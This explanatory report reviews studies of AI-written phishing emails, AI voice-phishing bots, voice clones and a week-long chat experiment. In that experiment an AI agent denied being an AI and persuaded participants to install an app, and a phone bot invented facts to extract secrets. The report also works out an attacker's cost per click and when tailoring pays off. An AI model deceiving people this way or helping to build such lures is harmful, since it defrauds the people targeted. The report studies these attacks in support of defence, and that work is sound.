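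The volunteers had also given an address that they presumably read, whereas many employees never open a given email. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a field trial at a large American public university, recorded openings for only half of the emails. If the same was true in Braunschweig, a click rate of 10.4% of delivered emails would be about 21% of opened emails, which alone would narrow the gap by a quarter.

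The attacks also differed. The volunteers had stated their university and field, which made it easy for Heiding and colleagues' tool to find the right person, and the researchers judged 88% of its profiles accurate and useful. The Braunschweig program started with only an email address. Heiding and colleagues also used stronger models and carefully developed instructions that drew on established principles of persuasion.

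Even the relative gains are consistent with each other. In the smaller trial, the model's emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks as the control email, compared with 1.8 times in Braunschweig. But the smaller trial's control group had only three clicks, so the interval around 4.7 is wide, from about 1.5 to 14, and includes 1.8.

The Braunschweig rate is the better guide for an ordinary employee who has had some training and isn't expecting the kind of message the attacker sends. The higher rate fits someone who is waiting for such a message. In most weeks, Joan would be like the Braunschweig staff, because she wouldn't be expecting a workshop invitation. If she had just asked several colleagues to recommend her for workshops, she would be closer to the volunteers.

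### Model-written emails without tailoring

Researchers tested whether a model could write a good generic lure before anyone tested individual tailoring on this scale. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 participants. Click rates were 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 19–28% for a control group. Emails that people wrote using a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts had click rates of 69–79%, and emails that combined GPT-4 with those rules had rates of 43–81%.

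*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) gives one figure for each type of email in the same experiment: 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the experts and 62% for GPT-4 with human editing. Its summary says that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated phishing", which is close to the rate for the emails that experts had edited and far above the rate for the fully automated ones.

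The gap between the model's click rate and the human experts' closed from 37 points to nothing in about a year, but this is weak evidence of how fast models improved. The model's rate rose by only 17 points, to 54% in the later trial, while the experts' rate fell by 20. Both the experts' emails and the participants had also changed between the trials. The researchers' own opinion of the text is better evidence, as they would have left 71% of the later emails unchanged, compared with 25% of those from 2023.

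Bethany and colleagues ran a much larger test of generic emails, on 9,129 employees. They studied lateral phishing, in which the lure seems to come from inside the organisation, as when an attacker has taken over a colleague's account. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation, which makes the two sets more likely to get similar results.

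The model's emails drew clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the professional's from 10.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Click rates clearly differed for only one of the three stories, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, where the model's version got 10.3% and the professional's 6.7%.

The story in the email mattered far more than who wrote it. A request that seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor got clicks from 21.5% of people, compared with 4.7% for a job offer from an unknown colleague. Neither email was tailored to anyone's interests or projects, yet the difference was more than fourfold, much larger than the gain from tailoring in Braunschweig. Changing only the apparent sender had a similar effect in the Indiana experiment. Bethany and colleagues also found that 44% of those who clicked went on to enter data.

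Generic emails written by a model can get even more clicks in some workplaces. According to Czybik and colleagues, Weinz and colleagues (2025) sent such emails in a study with 36,699 participants and recorded click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. That is three times the rate for tailored emails in Braunschweig, but click rates vary widely between organisations, so this doesn't mean that generic emails work better.

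### A test on older people

Most of these trials took place at universities. Reuters reporters worked with Fred Heiding for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, testing model-written lures on 108 older Americans who had volunteered for a study about emails. The volunteers came from a retirement community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 108 volunteers clicked, or 11%. This looks similar to the Braunschweig rate but measures something different, because each volunteer received between one and three emails and most had more than one chance to click. The rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268).

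The per-email rate is also the one to compare with the benchmark in the Reuters story, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted with a note on the method. That benchmark comes from the security firm Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the simulated lures its clients sent to their employees succeeded. The older volunteers did slightly better than the employees per email, although they appear to have done worse if the 11% figure is used instead.

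The reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, as a criminal might, which would raise the rate. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been more cautious than usual, which would lower it, because they knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days. The test had no comparison group that received emails written by people. It shows that ready-made lures from public chatbots can deceive some older people, but it can't show whether tailoring would have deceived more, because the emails were templates, not messages researched for each recipient.

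One of the 12 was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked on an offer of discounts for seniors. He told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked.

### Old models, new models

These click rates don't measure what current models achieve, because the models in the main trials were far weaker than those of December 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The models that wrote the tailored emails in Braunschweig were weaker still, even though the paper appeared in August 2026.

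A search found no field trials of emails tailored by 2026 models. The closest recent work is *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), a survey whose participants knew it was about phishing. They rated the most personalised messages as more convincing than the least personalised ones, and were more likely to say they would click on them. Survey answers are a poor substitute for actual clicks, so the result supports the idea that personalisation increases clicking but doesn't show by how much.

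Stronger models would probably raise the click rate for tailored emails, since the expert in Braunschweig more than doubled it with the same information. How far it could rise depends partly on how many people open the email. Bethany and colleagues found that 36% opened one version of the eclipse email, while 62% opened one that seemed to come from a supervisor. A better message can't persuade people who never open it, so reaching them would take a more convincing sender and subject line.

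## Which personal details help a lure, and which expose it?

The 1.8-fold gain from tailoring in Braunschweig is an average across emails that used very different facts about their recipients. Mentioning someone's employer, job, current project or colleagues can make a lure more believable, but the attacker may get these details wrong.

### Adding detail one level at a time

For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants entered their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, the first name of a colleague, and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote each participant eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose one response: open the link, investigate, delete or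 report. Four emails did not arrive, which left 1,436 ratings.

| Level | Details the model received | Average convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Convincingness rose by an average of 2.40 points per level, a small effect given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points. The odds of participants saying they would click rose by 28% per level.

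Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Someone with a 50% chance of clicking has odds of 1. Increasing those odds by 28% gives 1.28, or a 56% chance (1.28 ÷ 2.28). For someone with a 10% chance, the same increase in odds raises that chance to about 12.5%.

Three such steps would roughly double the odds (1.28³ = 2.1), but the odds calculated from the table's percentages are only about 1.6 times higher at the highest level than at the lowest. The figures differ because the 28% is an estimate for a given person, while the table averages over everyone. Some participants would click on almost everything or almost nothing, so extra detail hardly changes their answers, which makes the average increase smaller.

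Only level 4 clearly increased the intention to click compared with level 1. Adding job responsibilities made no difference to that intention, and the largest increase came with the colleague and the project.

How the model used the colleague's name may have mattered too. In 300 of the 358 emails at level 4, the sender was a named person who mentioned the colleague, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that they said this of only 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than at level 1, although the model had the same information for both groups. But Francia and colleagues looked at senders only after collecting the data, and the model chose the senders, so the emails may have differed in other ways that explain the gap.

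Participants also chose to report fewer of the more detailed emails, about 25% at level 1 and 16% at level 4. Part of the drop occurred because more participants would click, but those who wouldn't click were also more likely to delete the email without telling anyone.

These are all stated intentions from people who knew every email was simulated phishing. They said they would click on 36.9% of the emails overall, about three and a half times the click rate for tailored emails in Braunschweig, so the survey can't predict how many people would click at work. It is better for comparing the four levels, because the same people rated them all under the same conditions. But participants had typed in the details shortly before, and some may have been judging how well the model used them. A real attacker would also have to find the colleague's name first.

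### What participants noticed

Participants then explained what was convincing and what wasn't about their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails. The researchers sorted the comments by theme:

| Theme | Comments saying it helped | Comments saying it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, favour or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Fit with the person's work | 220 | 109 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Tone and style | 152 | 174 |
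| Apparent sender | 61 | 84 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
| Communication channel | 4 | 58 |

The counts show what people noticed but don't measure how much it changed their decisions. The researchers asked everyone for reasons for and against the email, so even a very convincing one attracted some criticism.

Details helped when they matched a person's routine. One participant said scheduling was an integral part of the job and found that part of the email the most persuasive. Wrong details raised suspicion. One person rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't write any, and another worked for an organisation with no events coordination team. Vagueness also raised suspicion, as when an email invited someone to a conference but said little about it.

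Other emails had plausible content but came through a channel the recipient didn't expect. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link, and another would have expected a phone call. The tone people expected also depended on their workplace. A casual email seemed normal to someone in a casual office, while another participant found a greeting too "white collar" for the people they dealt with. An attacker can learn about Joan Pettifer's groundwater project from a press release, but her department's habits are much harder to find online.

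An example from the paper's appendix shows that the amount of detail can matter little. A production manager gave 100 points to an email about staff benefits that used only the employer's name. An email that also used the manager's name and job title got 90, one that added job responsibilities got 50, and one that added a colleague and a project got 70. The manager would have clicked only on the first two. A message about benefits suits almost any employee, so it can fit well without personal details.

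### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

One might expect a program that knows more about someone to write a better lure. Czybik and colleagues found the opposite. They divided the people who were due to get model-tailored emails into three groups of about equal size, according to the length of the profile that the model had written about them. The comparison group of 600 who were sent generic emails included 200 people from each of the three:

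| Profile | Clicked on tailored email | Clicked on generic email | Advantage of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 2.3 times |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 1.8 times |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 1.2 times |

People with a large public presence may be warier, but they clicked on generic emails almost as often as the other two groups combined (5.5% compared with 6.0%). This is only weak evidence against their being warier of email in general, because the long-profile group made only ten clicks on generic emails. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.44 to 1.9, so these people could be half as likely to click as the others.

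Well-known researchers could also be wary of invitations like the tailored ones, because they probably get many from strangers. They may ignore most of them but still answer a survey about their own university.

Czybik and colleagues think it more likely that the model used rich profiles poorly. They compared the wording of the source material, the profiles and the emails. A score for how much wording a profile shared with its source fell from about 0.4 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium and 0.2 for long ones. The emails for people with long profiles also followed the profile's main topics less closely. They conclude that the model paraphrased and drifted away from concrete facts when it had more material.

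These measurements are weak support. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one. Because long profiles contain more words, the emails to that group may have contained more personal material, not less. The overlap between source and profile also fell sharply from short to medium profiles, but the click rate barely changed.

Profile length is also an imperfect measure of how much public information exists about someone. For example, mixing up the target with people who have similar names could make the profile longer and the email less accurate.

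Poor use of the material still seems more likely than general wariness, because people with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else. If so, the problem may be specific to small models. The stronger models in the trial by Heiding and colleagues produced inaccurate profiles for only 4% of participants. But that trial didn't compare people with rich and sparse profiles, so it can't show whether the extra information would make a better model's lures more effective.

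### Lures built from Instagram posts

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used details from people's social lives instead of their jobs. The researchers collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five language models write 17,916 emails based on the posts, but sent none of them. Most of the useful information about a person appeared in the first 10 to 15 posts. But a typical email used only one or two facts about its target, and the model made up most of the other names and places in it.

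The researchers then recruited 70 people online and divided them into two groups. One group rated model-written lures, and the other rated real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. There were 35 emails of each kind, and three people rated each one. Everyone also rated two genuine emails. On a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious), the model-written lures averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The people who saw the model-written lures found them less suspicious than the genuine emails, which they rated 3.11.

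The comparison favours the models. The genuine emails came from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old office email can look odd. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, so someone had already recognised them as phishing. They were also badly written. In a larger sample from the same database, only 51% read naturally, compared with nearly all of the model-written emails. Only 8.6% of that sample contained several personal details, although the researchers had selected it as spear phishing. The difference in suspicion therefore reflects better writing as well as personalisation.

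Among the 35 model-written lures, those that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion, with a rank correlation of −0.49. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the emails by suspicion exactly reversed their ranking by personalisation, and 0 would mean no relationship. Lures whose senders seemed more credible also aroused less suspicion (−0.44). With so few emails, the difference between the two correlations is too small to be meaningful. The same people gave all the ratings, so someone who distrusted an email may have marked it down on every question.

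Seven of the ten most suspicious lures were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. The type of story may explain part of this difference. The most suspicious lures were mainly threats, romantic approaches and offers of something in return for information. Such messages often come from strangers and are hard to connect to someone's life.

None of the participants was the intended recipient of the emails. They could see that an email mentioned a trip or a dog, but not whether the recipient had taken the trip or owned a dog. The study therefore shows that emails that look personal arouse less suspicion in outsiders, but not how the intended recipient would react to an incorrect personal detail.

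### Does the amount of detail matter more than its fit?

Extra details don't always make a lure stronger, and how well they fit the recipient seems to matter more than how many there are. In the survey, adding responsibilities to a name and job title had no effect on the intention to click, while participants gave mismatched details as a reason for distrust. In Braunschweig, the longest profiles were associated with the fewest clicks.

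Studies in real workplaces also suggest that lures work better when they fit the recipient's work or expectations. For *User Context* (2018), Greene, Steves and colleagues surveyed staff in a unit of about 70 people at NIST after three phishing exercises, to find out why click rates for the unit's first 12 lures had ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%. People who clicked and people who didn't had interpreted the same cues differently, depending on whether the email's story matched their work. Those who clicked worried about failing to respond to something important, while the others worried about downloading malicious software. Staff gave these explanations after the event, and those who hadn't clicked gave theirs a week later. But Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, also found that unsafe behaviour was associated with requests that matched people's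 expectations.

The same lure can fit some recipients better than others. In a presentation on its Phish Scale, NIST rates one lure as least to moderately difficult to detect for an organisation as a whole, but very difficult for a group of employees whose work it matches.

An attacker still needs some information to find a story that fits the target. For Joan, the useful facts are that she works on groundwater and speaks at conferences. Adding her degree and her last three papers might not make the workshop invitation more tempting, and naming a project she had never worked on could reveal that it is fake. These experiments don't show how much such a mistake would reduce the attacker's chance of success, because none of them deliberately compared correct details with the same number of wrong ones.

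## What happens when the lure can answer back?

If Joan Pettifer doubts the workshop invitation, the email can't reassure her, and if she deletes it, the attempt is over. But if she replies to ask who else is speaking, a language model can answer her and continue the deception as a conversation.

A conversation lets the deceiver build rapport before asking for anything, answer doubts, change approach after a refusal, and split a large request into small ones spread over days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) includes one scam victim's account of most of these tactics. A man the victim had been messaging offered to help with investing, and the victim refused because it seemed risky. The man praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort, and proposed a smaller step in which the victim would manage his account and decide how much to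 invest. He then described a future in which they would live as a couple in one city. The victim recalled being drawn in little by little.

The text of model-written scams shows a similar pattern. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on such scams, scored them on six principles of persuasion. Phone scams with several turns scored highest on all six, and those with a single turn scored lowest. One of the largest gaps was in "liking" (people agree more readily to requests from someone they like), where scams with several turns scored 1.00 and those with a single turn scored 0.41. These scores describe the scripts, not how people responded to them.

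### A week of chatting with an AI

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months winning someone's trust by text message, then steer that person towards a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could build that trust.

The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers didn't know that one of the two was an AI agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished.

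The human partners worked at the lead author's university and had six hours of training in real scammers' tactics. The human and AI partners had similar invented biographies and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. All chats were platonic and text-only. The AI agent waited before replying, made small typing errors, sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet, and denied being an AI if asked.

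The plan began with small talk about food, work and hobbies. On the fourth day the agent claimed to be ill, to draw sympathy. On the fifth day it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to install that app. The human partner used a different pretext to ask the participant to install a puzzle game. Both apps were harmless and stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

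When the request came from the AI, 46% of participants (about ten people) complied, compared with 18% (about four) when it came from the human. Participants also trusted the AI more on an overall score that averaged several questionnaires (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. For reliability, it could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

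### Who noticed the AI?

Some participants briefly doubted that their AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them explained the doubt away. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write its answers, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. The partner once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself a second time. Participants accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day.

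At the end of the week, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpreted oddities they had previously explained away. But the later task was also easier, because participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI and only had to pick the more likely one. During the week, they had to think of the possibility themselves. In signal detection theory, sensitivity in a choice between two options is d′ = √2 × z(share correct). Here that is 1.41 × 1.34, or about 1.9, twice the sensitivity people showed when judging emails in the Carnegie Mellon experiment. The participants apparently had enough evidence to tell the partners apart, but no reason to look for it.

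### What 22 people can show

Every participant chatted with both partners, so each person served as their own comparison, which makes a small sample more informative. The trust result is fairly solid for that reason, but the app result is weaker. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but report no test of it, and its significance depends on how many people installed both apps, which they don't report. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If two of the four refused the AI, that probability would be 11%.

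The interval around each rate is also wide. The AI's result was ten out of 22, so its true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 65%.

The experiment also had problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The two partners promoted different apps, and the AI had prepared participants for its request two days before making it. Participants also sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, so it may have won more trust just by being more available and attentive. That would still help a criminal, but it wouldn't show that the AI's individual messages were more persuasive.

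Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably raised compliance with both requests. A participant might well install an app for a researcher but not for a stranger who texts the wrong number. The ten people who dropped out lacked time or interest, and a real scammer would lose such people too.

In the experiment, a model from early 2025 could pass as human for a week with mostly well-educated people who weren't expecting an AI, and they trusted it more than they trusted briefly trained amateurs. This doesn't show that the model would beat professional scammers, or that 46% of people would hand over money.

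### A phone bot that asks for secrets

Phone calls add time pressure because the person has to respond while the caller waits. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, a system for phishing people by telephone. It transcribed what the person said, sent the text to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for a reply, and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.

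In one experiment, 240 people recruited online each played the secretary of an invented company and received three calls in random order. Two of the callers asked for harmless information, such as the company's address for a delivery. The other asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all fictitious. None of the participants knew beforehand that the callers were bots.

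In total, 124 of the 240 (52%) gave up the secret. The chief executive's number was the easiest to obtain, at 61%, followed by the social security number at 50% and the password at 44%. The researchers also gave four groups of 60 progressively stronger warnings before the calls:

| Briefing | Disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also: don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
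| Also: examples, such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also: the company has suffered phone attacks, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Warnings more than halved disclosure. Adding news of earlier attacks to the list of examples made little further difference, and a gap of three people could easily be chance. The list may have worked because it specified exactly what to refuse, so participants didn't have to judge whether the caller was honest.

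The secrets belonged to a fictional company, so participants lost nothing by disclosing them. On the other hand, they received the warnings minutes before the calls, when the advice was still fresh. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to real calls, and the fall from 77% to 33% may be larger than a yearly training course would achieve.

Of the 116 who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off instead of refusing outright, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking it to email the company's general address. The bot then hung up. ViKing's improvising sometimes exposed it. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, the bot made one up and described several meetings with him, and the participant ended the call.

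Recognising that the caller was an AI did not protect people much. After learning the truth, 82% said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, but if it is right, at least 81 of the 240 participants recognised the AI and still gave it the secret. They may not have found an AI caller suspicious, since automated callers aren't necessarily fraudulent and the participants' job was to help callers.

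Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls give people more chances to notice the deception. But hesitation could also lengthen a call, since someone who complies at once finishes quickly. Trouble with spelled-out passwords and numbers also prolonged some calls and made them more likely to fail.

### A larger test without a conversation

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of AI voice phishing. It had 4,100 American adult participants and used five scam stories and six voice models, all newer than ViKing's. Across the scams, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply.

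*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the same study, explains that each participant judged a single recording or transcript, so participants and callers couldn't respond to each other. The study therefore tested only the voice and the story. ViKing's participants disclosed something in a live call, while these participants predicted their own behaviour, and the 16.5% includes people who were unsure. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that newer systems are worse than ViKing or that people have become more careful.

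As with email, the story made a large difference. When a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress, 36.1% of participants complied, and the odds of complying were about five times as high as for a fake Mastercard call. The voice can't have been that of the participant's own sister, so the result shows how people respond to a family emergency, not how well a clone imitates someone they know. How persuasive participants found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not they thought the voice was human.

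### Is this a real person?

Someone who answers the phone may want to know whether the voice is human, or whether the caller is who they claim to be. The answers can differ, because a genuine appointment reminder may use a synthetic voice and an impostor may be human. Researchers have studied the first question much more than the second.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024; journal version 2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and asked 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips were easier to label, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds, so a phone call might give people more to judge by.

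At first sight, newer synthetic voices don't seem to have made people much worse at catching fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online listening game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, down from 72.9% in 2021, but they correctly accepted only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7%.

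Players got worse at telling real voices from fake ones between the two games, with d′ falling from about 1.2 to 0.9. This doesn't quite fit Müller and Choong's conclusion that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthetic speech but have become more distrustful. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real voices. Part of the change may come from the material, since both the real recordings and the fakes differed between the games. Fakes from commercial services were among the hardest to detect. Players caught 61.3% of them, close to the figure Barrington and colleagues found.

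In the study by Heiding and colleagues, listeners recognised 70.3% of AI callers as AI, but they recognised human callers as human only 24–46% of the time. They seem to have been suspicious of scam calls in general rather than good at telling AI voices from human ones.

### Is this the person I know?

To test identity, researchers usually play two recordings and ask whether the same person is speaking. Barrington and colleagues did this with a second group of 304 listeners, without mentioning AI. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played recordings of 100 public figures to 1,290 listeners.

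| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues: judged "same" by the median listener | Tang and Groh: share of "same" judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

Listeners heard the clone as a different person in 41% of judgements, the figure Tang and Groh emphasise, but they also heard two genuine recordings of one speaker as different people 31% of the time. The clone therefore did only ten percentage points worse than the real voice. The task was also harder in general than in the earlier study, where each speaker had recorded all the clips through the same web application. Tang and Groh's recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and the speakers in each mismatched pair shared a gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

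Neither experiment tested whether people could recognise a relative's voice. Barrington's speakers were strangers, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener didn't identify the public figure. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have robust mental representations of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool people who know the speaker.

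The evidence on familiar voices is limited and not reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners heard a cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly identified it as a clone in only 37% of cases. We can't work out how well they could tell the clone from the real voice without knowing how often they also doubted the real one.

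*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to a real scam, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, but with so few participants and no comparison call, the study can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. The number alone can matter. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues phoned 3,000 unsuspecting people at a university and found that a faked caller ID made them significantly more likely to disclose their social security numbers.

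A call about a family emergency also differs from the laboratory task, in which listeners calmly compare two clips. A parent hears a crying voice on a bad line and can blame the crying or the line for anything that sounds wrong. Ringing the relative back on a known number would avoid having to judge the voice.

### Does answering back make the difference?

It is tempting to credit the high rates in the romance and telephone experiments to the AI's ability to respond. Neither design can show that. Measuring the effect of adaptation requires the same persuader, with the same goal, both with and without the ability to react. Gressel and colleagues compared an AI with humans who could also respond, and Figueiredo and colleagues varied only the briefing. The studies that make the right comparison are about opinions, not scams:

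| Study | Could the persuader respond? | Same kind of persuader without responses? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Yes, for a week | No | Installing an app |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Yes, in one call | No | Disclosing invented secrets |
| Heiding and colleagues | No | No live version to compare | Stated willingness to comply |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Yes | Yes | Political opinions |
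| *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* | Yes | Yes | Opinions and confidence |

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either discussed a political issue with a model or read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 percentage points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of the gain may come from extra time and arguments rather than from replies that suited the person.

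Other results point to a smaller effect or none. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that static messages and live conversations were about equally effective at shifting opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the gap in persuasiveness between models and humans was not significantly different in four interactive designs than in eight one-message designs. With so few studies, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The gap could also stay the same even if conversation made both models and humans more persuasive.

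Changing an opinion slightly is also different from getting someone to act. An email fails when the recipient says no, but a caller can try again, and the small requests in a romance scam may matter more than any argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes the effect of repeated conversations, even on opinions, as an open question. Its persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and an assistant that someone had used for months would start with far more trust.

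A fair test for scams would be difficult to build, because a partner who ignores direct questions seems strange as well as unresponsive. Researchers could instead remove one ability at a time. They could let the same model chat normally with everyone, then randomly decide whether it may try again after a refusal. The difference in compliance would measure what the second attempt adds. An easier first step would be to count, in recordings of calls like ViKing's, how many people gave up the secret only after first refusing.

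## What does cheap tailoring change for criminals?

A criminal who writes lures by hand has to choose victims carefully. Joan Pettifer can't approve large payments, so the criminal's time would be better spent on her university's finance director. A language model can tailor an email to Pettifer for about three cents, so the criminal no longer has that reason to leave her alone.

### The cost of a click

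Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches for the Braunschweig experiment and estimated the computing cost at about $100, assuming a rented graphics processor at $2 an hour. That paid for 4,010 emails in about 50 hours, or one every 45 seconds. The 3,310 emails they sent cost $99, at $0.03 each, and drew 330 clicks, which is $0.30 per click. They also mention a budget of $150 for the same emails, which would raise the cost per click to $0.45.

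The expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails by hand, and 24 people clicked. Each click took about 29 minutes of skilled work, which would cost $16.80 at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, or $1.09 at a global average of $2.25. In the same time, one processor could have generated about 930 emails, which would have drawn about 93 clicks.

Having an expert write lures by hand still makes sense for valuable targets, because it more than doubles the chance of a click compared with using the model. At the American wage, each extra click costs about $29, which is a small expense if the person who clicks can approve a large transfer.

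The $0.03 doesn't include the cost of writing the program, buying web domains or turning a click into money. Spam filtering would have added little to the cost per email, because the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test.

Most criminals would be choosing between tailored email and generic mass email, not between a model and a human expert. Tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% among people with public information about them, at a cost of about $0.66 per additional click. If every email also costs a cent for domains, as Heiding and colleagues estimate, a click costs about $0.17 with generic email and $0.39 with tailored email. A criminal with a fixed budget and unlimited addresses would therefore get more clicks from generic email. Tailoring is worth the extra cost when targets are limited, as they are for someone trying to get into one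 particular organisation.

### One click in a group

An attacker who wants to get into an organisation may need only one person to click. If each of *n* people clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 people, that chance is 55% at the 3.9% click rate for generic email and 88% at the 10% click rate for tailored email.

The 3.9% comes mostly from people with no public information about them, so the middle column below gives a fairer baseline:

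| People in the group | Generic, all recipients (3.9%) | Generic, people with public information (5.9%) | Tailored by a model (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 26% | 41% |
| 20 | 55% | 70% | 88% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Tailoring makes the most difference in small groups. In a department of 100, a generic email is already almost certain to get a click.

Treating colleagues' clicks as independent is a simplification. Colleagues share training, workloads and habits, so a story that suits one of them often suits the rest, and clicks cluster in some teams. Suppose half of all 20-person teams have a click rate of 2% and the other half 18%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one click in a randomly chosen team falls from 88% to 66%. Colleagues also warn each other, and an early report may let the security team delete the remaining emails.

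The attacker may also need people to enter data after they click. If 44% of those who clicked did so, as in the trial by Bethany and colleagues, the chance that at least one of 20 people, acting independently, enters data would be 59%.

### Where the 50-fold profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues write that AI automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large campaigns. Their model calculates a criminal's profit per hour of work, after subtracting what an ordinary job would pay:

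profit per hour = (*p* × *q* × *m* − *C*) ÷ *t* − *w*

Here *p* is the click rate, *q* the share of clicks that bring in money (the conversion rate), *m* the amount per victim, *C* the running cost per email, *t* the working time per email in hours, and *w* the hourly wage the criminal gives up.

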